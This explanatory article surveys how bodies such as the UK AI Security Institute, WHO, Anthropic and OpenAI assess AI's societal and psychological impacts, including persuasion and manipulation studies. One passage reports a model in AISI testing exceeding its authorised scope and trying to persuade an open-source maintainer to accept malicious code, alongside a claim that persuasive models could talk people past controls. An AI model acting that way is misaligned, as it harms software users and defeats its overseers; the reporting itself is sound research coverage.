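# How organisations assess the societal impacts of AI, including psychological and social harm

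## What it means to assess the societal impact of AI

Societal impact assessment is the systematic study of how AI systems affect individuals, groups and institutions once people use them. Much of it now concerns chatbots and assistants built on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write replies. The questions range from personal ones, such as whether someone who talks to a chatbot every night becomes more or less lonely, to economic ones, such as whether employers are still hiring junior writers. Government institutes, AI companies, universities and campaign groups study these questions using conversation logs, experiments, surveys, interviews and records of individual cases. Some of this work examines psychosocial harm, which is damage to a person's mental health, relationships, sense of reality or sense of competence.

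Assessing societal impact differs from capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do and can often run overnight with no human involved. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, classifies a model's outputs as its primary effects. It classifies the changes those outputs cause in people's lives, such as a shift in who makes decisions at work or a skill that fades over the years, as secondary and tertiary effects. Most existing evaluation examines only the outputs.

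### A test score and a changed mind

Persuasion is a good example because researchers have measured it both ways. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into donating money. The score is the average sum donated. No people take part, so the test does not measure changes in anyone's beliefs.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. Seven different models came first on at least one test. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). If all nine tests measured the same trait, they should have ranked the models in roughly the same order.

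One problem with a score is that it mixes how well a model can persuade with whether it will. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 placed in the top two on four of the five tests of honest argument, and in the bottom two on all three stable tests of manipulation. It refused every game in one of those three. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Someone who saw only the overall score could mistake a model with strong safeguards for one that is poor at persuading.

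Researchers have to involve people to measure impact. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants how far they agreed with a stance on UK policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and asked the question again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters moved opinion 8.3 percentage points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

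*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how it affected people. The researchers instructed the company's Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, on some participants. With others, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions had more effect than the cards on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less belief change. The number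 of tactics was therefore a poor guide to how people's opinions changed, although the instruction to manipulate did strengthen more people's beliefs about investments.

People can change their opinion without changing what they do. In experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), short conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so the versions that shifted opinion most did not reliably get more signatures. Studies also differ considerably in what they measure. The seven in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used outcomes ranging from how effective people thought a message was to whether they complied with a request.

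### One person, a group, an institution

AI can affect individuals, groups, and institutions or economies, and evidence that settles a question at one level may be useless at another.

Suppose a man stops sleeping and comes to believe that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission. His transcripts, his doctor's notes and his family's account can show in detail what happened, but not how often it happens to other people or whether he would have fallen ill anyway. Other harms develop more slowly. Emotional dependence, meaning reliance on an AI system for emotional needs with distress when access is lost, may take months to develop, so researchers have to follow the same people over time.

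Assessing effects on groups requires numerical evidence, with enough people in each group to compare. An average over all users can hide a bad effect on teenagers or on people with a history of psychosis. It can also hide differences between countries. When Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in Britain and the United States, they found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons, which a trial run only on Americans would have missed.

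Researchers can rarely run experiments on a whole economy or political system, because they cannot randomly assign AI to some labour markets and not others. They rely instead on employment statistics, comparisons between occupations that AI affects more and less, and records from schools, courts or newsrooms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. These signs may not reflect AI's effect, since interest rates and many other factors also influence hiring. The same report classes weakened critical thinking and excessive trust in AI as systemic risks, although both occur in individuals, so individual and societal impacts overlap. It also found, as Computer Weekly reported, that systematic data on the prevalence and severity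 of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks.

### The layered framework

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, was an early attempt to fit such different evidence into one scheme. It draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions between machines, operators and surroundings as well as to broken parts. It takes from this field the idea that whether a capability is dangerous depends on context, and proposes three layers of evaluation, each adding more context than the last.

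Their worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators check how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they check whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is using the system and on details such as whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the systemic impact layer, they look for damage to public knowledge or to trust in the media, which depends partly on whether a country has working fact-checkers and news sources that people rely on. Evaluators can work on the layers in any order or all at once. Some effects are visible only at the systemic layer. A harm too small to detect in any single user may show up across a population, and people may come to trust a system more because their friends and colleagues all use it, which an experiment on isolated individuals would not reveal.

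Weidinger and colleagues also used the layers to classify every evaluation they knew of up to October 2023, and found that most were at the capability layer. Few tested for harm to human autonomy. Even the 83 tests of how models represent social groups did not cover age, religion, nationality, disability or class.

Later counts suggest that the imbalance has lasted. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers released with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It found the developers' reporting sparse, often superficial, and in decline on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. The survey covered only impacts that a developer can examine without knowing who will use the model, so it excluded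 effects on trust, inequality and the labour market.

Who builds the tests may explain some of this. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that clinicians and teachers are often well placed to notice what AI does to people, but may lack the technical means to turn an observation into a test. People who have the technical means do not always use them carefully. The paper cites a review of 445 benchmarks, only 16% of which involved any statistical testing.

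### Whether diffuse harms belong to "AI safety"

People in the field disagree about whether the outermost layer is part of "AI safety". The label matters because it affects who gets grants, jobs and invitations to advise governments. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Research on bias, privacy and misinformation developed largely in a separate community.

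Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that "AI safety" should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject definitions limited to catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering. They reason that harm reduction is what the field's central and marginal topics have in common, and that a broad definition makes funders and officials judge each project on its merits. Work on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on justice for people AI has already harmed, can still fall outside the definition because it does not aim to reduce harm.

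In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), a group mostly at the University of York, argue for a narrower definition of AI safety. Conventional system safety deals with physical harm to people, property and the environment. They would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harms such as the erosion of democratic norms. A safety engineer has to identify a hazard, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The group argues that this procedure doesn't work for systemic harms, because they are indirect, take years to appear and depend on politics and culture as much as on the AI system. They also share the concern of the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched "safety" to take in "pretty much all values under the sun".

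They think psychological harm passes their test because assessors can trace it. They illustrate this with a bow-tie diagram, a standard tool of risk analysis. The unwanted event, such as abusive output from a chatbot, goes in the middle. Its causes go on the left, with the controls that might prevent it, and its consequences, including distress, go on the right, with the controls that might limit them. They define psychological harm broadly enough to include passing frustration. A system counts as unsafe only when the risk of harm is unacceptable, though, and the risk of a little frustration seldom is. They cite a precedent from social media law, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, which defines harm as "physical or psychological".

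The practical objection to systemic harms is sound for engineering risk assessment. It does not rule out studying them elsewhere, and Fearnley and colleagues do not claim that it does; they classify them under "ethical AI". The distinction between systemic and other harms is also less clear than their proposal suggests. In one of their own cases, clinicians burn out because an AI phone assistant takes the easy consultations and leaves them only the hard ones. The distress is psychological, but its cause is a reorganised workplace, and examining the assistant's output would not reveal it. Weidinger and colleagues start from the same engineering tradition and conclude that evaluators must look at whole societies, so the tradition alone does not determine whether assessments should include systemic harms.

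Official practice began with a broad view of societal impact. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave its new institute, now called the AI Security Institute, a remit that included psychological impacts, manipulation, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy.

### Earlier attempts to study what technology does to people

The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the consequences of new technology. The office produced about 750 reports under a board drawn equally from both parties, and usually set out policy options without choosing among them. Critics complained that its reports came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. The office depended on Congress alone for its funding, and its neutrality did not stop a new majority from ending that funding in 1995.

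From 1990, the American funders of the Human Genome Project set aside between 3% and 5% of their genome budgets for research on ethical, legal and social implications. Scholars were therefore studying genetic privacy and discrimination before most genetic tests existed, which shows that a budget rule can get such research started early. The arrangement's weaknesses were that the scholars had no direct route into policy and were funded by the enterprise they were studying.

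In an algorithmic impact assessment, the findings determine what an organisation must do. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete a questionnaire before they automate certain decisions about people. The answers produce an impact level from one to four, and higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as outside review or a human making the final decision. But departments complete the questionnaire themselves before the system is in use, so it records expected rather than observed effects.

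Social media companies had observed many effects of their products but kept most of these findings private. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research that became public only because Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked it. According to one slide, Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems. Outsiders could not check either interpretation against the full data.

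### Correlation, cause and size

The Instagram slide also relied on girls' survey answers, and people can be wrong about what is making them unhappy. Much research on AI has the same weakness.

Suppose a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users. This is a correlation, meaning that heavy use and loneliness tend to occur together. The survey cannot establish causation, meaning that a change in one brings about a change in the other. The chatbot may make people lonelier, lonely people may seek out the chatbot, or something else, such as a divorce, may have led to both.

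A control group is the usual remedy. Researchers give one group of people the chatbot and a comparable group something else, then compare the outcomes. If researchers assign people at random, the two groups will be alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure. What the control group gets also affects the result. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group's cards were written as reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, which may be part of why the AI looked less persuasive on health than on finance.

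Selection bias arises when the people in a study differ systematically from the people it is supposed to describe. For example, a survey of a companion app's current users misses everyone who stopped using it, and a collection of lawsuits leaves out users who felt better. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because it only sorts people who have already signed up, often through websites that pay them to take part in studies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares field tests of AI with drug trials, which start small and controlled and then expand to ordinary use, where new side effects may appear.

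Effect size is how big a difference is. A "statistically significant" result is one that chance alone would seldom produce, and in a large enough study even a trivial difference can be significant. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 users. When they hid some of the positive posts in people's news feeds, the share of positive words in those people's own posts was about a tenth of a percentage point lower. The effect on any one person was negligible, but the researchers argued that even smaller effects would add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across the whole network. Companies and critics now reason about chatbots in the same way. Their estimates depend on the assumption that an effect seen in a short experiment persists in ordinary use.

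## Government and international bodies and what they choose to study

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run some of the largest experiments on how AI affects people. Ministers set it up in November 2023 within what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Companies voluntarily let it test models before release, but it has no power under UK law to demand access. MPs listed this gap in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

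Much of the AI Security Institute's work is testing what AI models can do, such as whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack. But two of the six risk areas in its May 2025 *Our Research Agenda* concern people and institutions. The Societal Resilience team follows how AI spreads through workplaces, services and homes. The Human Influence team runs experiments on how AI systems change what people think, feel and do. The other four areas are cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and "dual-use" science, which is research that can be used for peaceful or harmful purposes.

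### Tracking AI across society

AISI started its Societal Resilience work in 2025 because it did not know how critical sectors were using AI, how fast others would adopt it, or how well the country would cope. The team focuses on the sectors that matter most to people's lives, especially where people cannot control or consent to their contact with AI. It wants to model how widely people over-rely on AI, how unreliable answers affect health and security, and whether labour market changes threaten economic stability. It also plans to study the mass spread of AI-generated content and the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

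Another concern is how AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, interact with one another. A group of agents can cause problems that no test of a single agent would reveal. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the example of financial markets, where trading agents that react to one another could make prices more volatile and might set off a crash or a liquidity crisis, in which sellers cannot find buyers.

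The AI Security Institute's job advert *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* describes work with data on consumer use, measurements of how quickly people and firms adopt AI, and incident reports. It also lists interviews, case studies and field observations, which are intended to explain the figures. In spring 2026 the institute published an analysis of 177,000 tools built for AI agents to work out what tasks agents perform. Such a catalogue shows what developers have equipped agents to do, but it is much weaker evidence of how people are affected when agents use those tools.

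### Studying influence on individuals

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, sets out the Human Influence team's approach. Anna Gausen, a researcher on the team, defines influence as an AI system convincing someone to do, believe or feel something that they otherwise would not have. This is a broad definition, since it also covers a chatbot that talks a reluctant user into seeing a doctor. The research agenda narrows it to three risks:

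- overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, meaning deliberate attempts to influence people in ways that reduce their autonomy
- para-social relationships, which are one-sided emotional bonds that can leave a user open to manipulation
- imperceptible influence, in which a system steers people for commercial or political ends without their noticing.

Surveys are of little use for studying imperceptible influence, because people cannot report what they did not notice. Researchers can detect it experimentally by comparing the choices of people who used different versions of a system.

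Gausen describes five ways to evaluate influence, from the least to the most resource-intensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate someone. They can have it talk to a simulated user over many turns and watch for manipulative behaviour, or ask experts to try to provoke such behaviour. After release, they can analyse logs of real conversations. The fifth is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to different AI systems or conditions at random.

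The team prefers trials because an argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already thought and where they encounter it, and because influence can build up over repeated conversations. But trials are slow and need many participants, so the team also builds tests that it can run on each new model. One of these, RealityTest, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. It covers text and speech in five languages.

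By Gausen's count, the team had studied nearly 100,000 people by December 2025. Most of this work was persuasion experiments, but it also included a month-long trial of relationships with AI and games of deception. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) gives a lower total of over 80,000. Other projects have examined sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at their expense) and whether people follow personal advice from chatbots. The team has also surveyed the public about how human-like a chatbot should be.

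Gausen argues that influence matters to other risks too, because a model that can talk people into helping it may get past controls it could not break alone. AISI saw something similar in its own testing in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had authorised and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Such cases would give a security institute a reason to employ psychologists even if it had no interest in wellbeing.

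### Which risks qualify

When AISI chooses research areas, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and that a government-backed organisation is well placed to reduce. The Societal Resilience team applies similar criteria: the harm must be serious, current or near-term frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) must enable it, and the team must think it feasible to track, monitor and mitigate.

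In July 2025 the AI Security Institute announced the priorities the team had chosen on this basis: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The first priority covered dependence on AI in energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications, so it did not include a student who stops learning to write because a chatbot does it. The team placed education, healthcare, justice, the labour market and the information ecosystem in a broader group of topics it was interested in monitoring.

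Under these criteria, an old scoring system that wrongly accuses benefit claimants of fraud would not qualify, however much damage it did, because it has nothing to do with frontier AI. Requiring that researchers can track a harm also favours harms that leave records, such as fraud reported to banks and police, over a slow loss of skill or confidence. The team reduces this problem by developing new methods of collecting data, so it may be able to track more harms in future. For now, its priorities are a poor guide to which societal harms are largest.

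AISI has set the scope of its research differently at different times. Vallance (2025), in *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, reported for BBC News that the institute concentrated on societal impacts closely tied to AI's abilities, rather than "diffuse" economic or environmental effects. Yet its agenda in May 2025 included labour-market change. In February 2026, less than two months after the BBC report, AISI published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity on common workplace tasks, alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit.

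### Who does the work

Christopher Summerfield, who leads the Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford, is one of two research directors at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and has led its work on societal impacts. AISI's staff come from several disciplines. Its advert for a junior post on the Human Influence team, *Research Assistant*, invited applications from people with experience in psychology, cognitive science, human–computer interaction, computational social science or computer science. Applicants needed strong coding and statistics skills and experience running experiments on people.

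Societal research also needs engineers to build the chat platforms that participants use and the systems that collect the data. *Research Engineer*, a June 2026 job advert for the AI Security Institute's Societal Impacts team, describes typical projects. One is a study in which several people and several AI systems talk and play a game together. Another is a pipeline that gathers publicly available AI agents from the web and analyses them.

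Most offers for that post were between £65,000 and £145,000. At the lowest grade the basic salary was £39,850 and a "technical allowance" made up the rest, which is how AISI pays more than ordinary civil service rates. Successful candidates must pass a criminal record check and security clearance. AISI offers access to models before their release and the freedom to pursue research "without product pressure".

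### What the 2025 change of name altered

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

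In a written statement published by UK Parliament, Kyle said that the AI Security Institute's new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the earlier record. The institute's founding document included systemic discrimination in its remit. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set it up, had promised that it would explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation". Three months before the name change, the institute listed impacts on society among the five areas its tests covered. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) said that his department would deal with bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination by AI.

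Critics responded at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed" and doubted that the government still had a plan for them. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change another downgrade of ethics. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) focused more on AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. AI Now considers those uses a security risk in themselves.

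The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a broader criticism in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It argued that AISI would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator" and would neglect systems that fail without being attacked or misused. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane but not whether it is safe.

That prediction was wrong. The agenda that AISI published less than three months later included autonomous systems and introduced Societal Resilience as a new activity. Harms such as over-reliance on AI or agents destabilising a market can occur without anyone committing a crime. AISI also kept recruiting for societal research under its new name, the AI Security Institute. In one advert it sought scientists to study whether AI can change people's political and social views and how it might endanger psychological wellbeing. Both societal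 teams were still among its research areas in 2026.

Birtwistle's complaint about bias has held up better, since none of the six risk areas covers bias. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that the government had taken important steps on some risks, "especially around national security", but that serious threats to equality and privacy remained. The report describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without good reason. Several regulators deal with parts of the problem, but none coordinates the others.

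It is less clear how the change affected the balance of effort within AISI. Between the name change and October 2026, twelve posts on its blog carried the label of the Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in models and their safeguards, and four carried the Human Influence label. But many posts had no label, and a trial with thousands of participants takes longer than a test of a new model, so the count is a poor guide to budgets. Crime is prominent in the societal work. It is one of the Societal Resilience team's four priorities, and the June 2026 advert lists criminal activity first among the risks that the Societal Impacts team studies.

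AISI is also no longer the only British public body studying emotional reliance on AI. In November 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a collection of research on how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, so it can use such evidence to regulate companies the Act covers, whereas AISI can only advise.

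### Institutes in other countries

The United States also set up an AI safety institute in 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In 2024 NIST began a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which resembles the layered approach of Weidinger and colleagues. Evaluators test a model, ask people to try to break its safeguards, and then study how ordinary users interact with it. The pilot used low-stakes tasks such as meal planning and travel advice, so it tested the method more than it studied psychological harm.

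In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Like the British change, the American one emphasised security. The two institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

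The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, relies more on obligations for companies. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's definition of manipulation covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

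The code requires signatories to assess manipulation, but it includes risks to public mental health only in a longer list of harms that they should consider when looking for further systemic risks. A signatory may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to mental health and go no further. This difference matters for psychosocial harm because someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot is not obviously a victim of manipulation in the code's sense.

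The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets priorities for researchers worldwide. It makes societal resilience one of its four main areas, with sections on monitoring the AI ecosystem and responding to incidents, and it treats assessing "downstream" impacts as part of risk assessment. The agenda may influence what others fund, but it is not a programme of studies. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI systems in 2024. Its ten headings include manipulation and fairness. Canada's institute supports both academic research and government-directed projects. The Canadian and Australian institutes each have a partnership with AISI.

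Several of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which gathered in Seoul in July 2026. A joint exercise a year earlier tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. An international trial of psychological effects would be harder to organise, but Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries, which are a good reason to want one.

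### The World Health Organization workshop

Health bodies have approached the subject through mental illness and its treatment. On 29 January 2026 more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and public policy met online to discuss people's use of generative AI for emotional support. The Delft Digital Ethics Centre at Delft University of Technology organised the workshop with support from the World Health Organization (WHO), which the centre advises on the governance of AI in health. The three recommendations in WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026), published in March, came from the participants' discussions and are not formal WHO guidelines.

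The participants wanted governments, health systems and industry to recognise the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern. They included all generative AI because many people, especially the young, seek support from general chatbots that nobody designed or tested for mental health. The organisers' account, Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), uses "risk", a stronger word than WHO's "concern".

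They also recommended that impact assessments and monitoring include mental health. Mondai's examples of what to measure include conditions that affect health, such as how connected people are to others. Short-term measures include symptoms of depression and whether a chatbot refers someone in crisis to a clinician, and long-term ones include emotional dependence. Researchers can test referrals from a chatbot's replies alone, but they need to study users for the other measures.

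Researchers are still some way from agreeing on how to judge whether AI tools help or harm young people. Caroline Figueroa, who trained as a medical doctor and studies young people's use of AI at Delft, told the workshop that the field urgently needs a consensus. Without one, a study that measures loneliness and another that measures symptoms may both be correct and still reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

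The third recommendation was that developers design mental health tools with clinicians and people who have experienced mental illness, including young people. A chatbot's response to someone who mentions suicide should suit the person's language, culture and circumstances. The organisers worried that a badly judged response could make people distrust crisis lines and clinics as well as the chatbot. They also put more emphasis than WHO did on connecting AI tools with human therapists.

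Holly Coole of the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator described a further difficulty for regulators in deciding when a digital tool counts as a medical device, and called for international agreement on this. The UK considers the manufacturer's stated purpose and claims, the product's marketing, and how people use it in practice. Actual use is important for general chatbots because their makers may claim no medical purpose while many users treat them as counsellors.

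WHO is setting up a consortium of research institutions to help its member states adopt AI in health care responsibly, and candidate members met in Delft in March 2026. The workshop's conclusions will also inform a roadmap for WHO and others. Neither step funds the studies the participants wanted. Claudi Bockting, a professor of clinical psychology at the University of Amsterdam, called for independent investment in testing how chatbots affect mental health around the world.

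## Teams and jobs inside AI companies

Independent researchers who study how chatbots affect mental health usually have to recruit participants. The companies that make the chatbots have records of millions of people's conversations with them, and can change the product if a study finds harm. Anthropic has a research team for this work, while OpenAI relies more on safety staff, clinicians and outside advisers. All of these people depend on the company they are assessing for access to the evidence, and often for their pay.

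### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Deep Ganguli started and leads Anthropic's Societal Impacts team. He has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and was the founding research director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to his website. Field (2025) reported in The Verge article *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* that Ganguli decided to leave academia after reading OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model that could do things he had not thought possible. His friend Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and formerly OpenAI's policy director, hired him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people".

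Ganguli worked alone at first, when Anthropic was only a research lab. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before the company launched its chatbot, Claude. In her first paper there, she examined whether the opinions chatbots express fairly represent views from around the world. The team still had only three members when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on a public consultation in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans deliberated on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their rules with its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and made some changes. Saffron Huang, who co-founded the non-profit, later joined the team.

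Before Claude's launch, the team tested models and tried to predict how people would use them. After the launch, it had no way to see what the growing number of users were doing. Miles McCain, a research engineer, built a tool called Clio (now Anthropic Insights), which sorts conversations into topics and shows researchers only the totals. Teams across the company now use it.

By December 2025 the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people. Most had come from universities or non-profits. Ganguli met Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, every month to discuss how the research could influence products, but he did not talk regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, not realising that the team was already discussing how to do it. That work became the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people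 use Claude in different places and what this could mean for the economy. Executives rarely assigned projects to the team, so its members had considerable freedom, but colleagues did not always know what the team was working on.

Field wrote that Anthropic's big competitors, including OpenAI and Meta, had no direct counterpart to the team. Some of them do research the same subjects, and Google DeepMind's staff, for example, produced the layered framework and the manipulation study described earlier. Field found it unusual that Anthropic had a permanent group covering subjects from emotional support to elections.

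### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a larger body, the Anthropic Institute, led by Clark, who became the company's Head of Public Benefit. The institute also took in the Economic Research team and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, especially in areas such as hacking. The institute began with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact*. In its announcement, Anthropic promised that the institute would listen to workers whose jobs are at risk and let what it heard influence its research. The company kept its lobbying and policy staff in a separate Public Policy team.

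Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (May 2026) divides the institute's research into four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, threats and resilience, "AI systems in the wild", and AI's use in research and development. The third area belongs mainly to the Societal Impacts team. One of its questions is what happens to a society's beliefs, writing and ways of solving problems when much of the population consults the same few models. Another is how to detect whether people are losing the ability to think critically because they defer to AI. The institute also wants to know whether a product's design can make people more active or more passive, just as television mostly left people watching while computers made it easier for them to create things.

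Some of the economic questions are also about how people build careers and find meaning. If AI does the work of junior lawyers and analysts, it is unclear how people will gain the experience they need for senior roles. If paid work becomes less central, people may need other sources of meaning, so the institute proposes to study populations for whom work has been scarce or optional.

None of the agenda's questions mentions loneliness, emotional dependence or mental illness. The closest is a general question about how to measure changes in behaviour like those social media caused. Even so, Ganguli told Field in late 2025 that his team would prioritise emotional uses of Claude over the following six months, and the team's current page on Anthropic's website lists wellbeing and relationships among its subjects. But an outsider could not use the agenda to hold the institute to any particular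 study of psychosocial harm.

Anthropic says the institute will influence company decisions about what to disclose and how to release new technology. It gives the Economic Index as an example of disclosure. For releases, it cites analyses of cyber threats that informed Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. Neither example involves changing how Claude treats a vulnerable user.

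The company also expects the institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is charged with keeping Anthropic focused on the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust helped develop the agenda and contributes the closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The report assesses the company's own progress on safety, democracy and prosperity, and Anthropic plans to publish one every year.

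### OpenAI's advisers and dissolved teams

OpenAI has repeatedly moved its work on AI's effects on society between teams. In October 2024 it disbanded its team for AGI Readiness (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) and moved the staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). The team's economic researchers came under different management.

A month earlier, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit all of humanity. It disbanded that team too in early 2026 and transferred all seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quoted his plan to study "how the world will change in response to AI". He had left OpenAI by August.

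Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026 after less than a year. Her work covered ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. A Financial Times source cited in Ramesh (2026), *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*, said she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly. OpenAI replied that ethics does not belong to one person or team and that several research teams deal with it as they build models. That is a reasonable way to get ethical questions in front of engineers, but it leaves nobody whose main job is to raise them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone does.

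In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside experts to advise it on mental health (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Its members include a researcher on young people's use of social media, a cognitive neuroscientist who studies child development, and a psychologist who designs digital treatments for depression and anxiety. OpenAI said that the council would meet regularly, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, but that the company would "remain responsible" for its decisions. Ars Technica's report on the launch, *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*, pointed out that no member specialised in suicide prevention.

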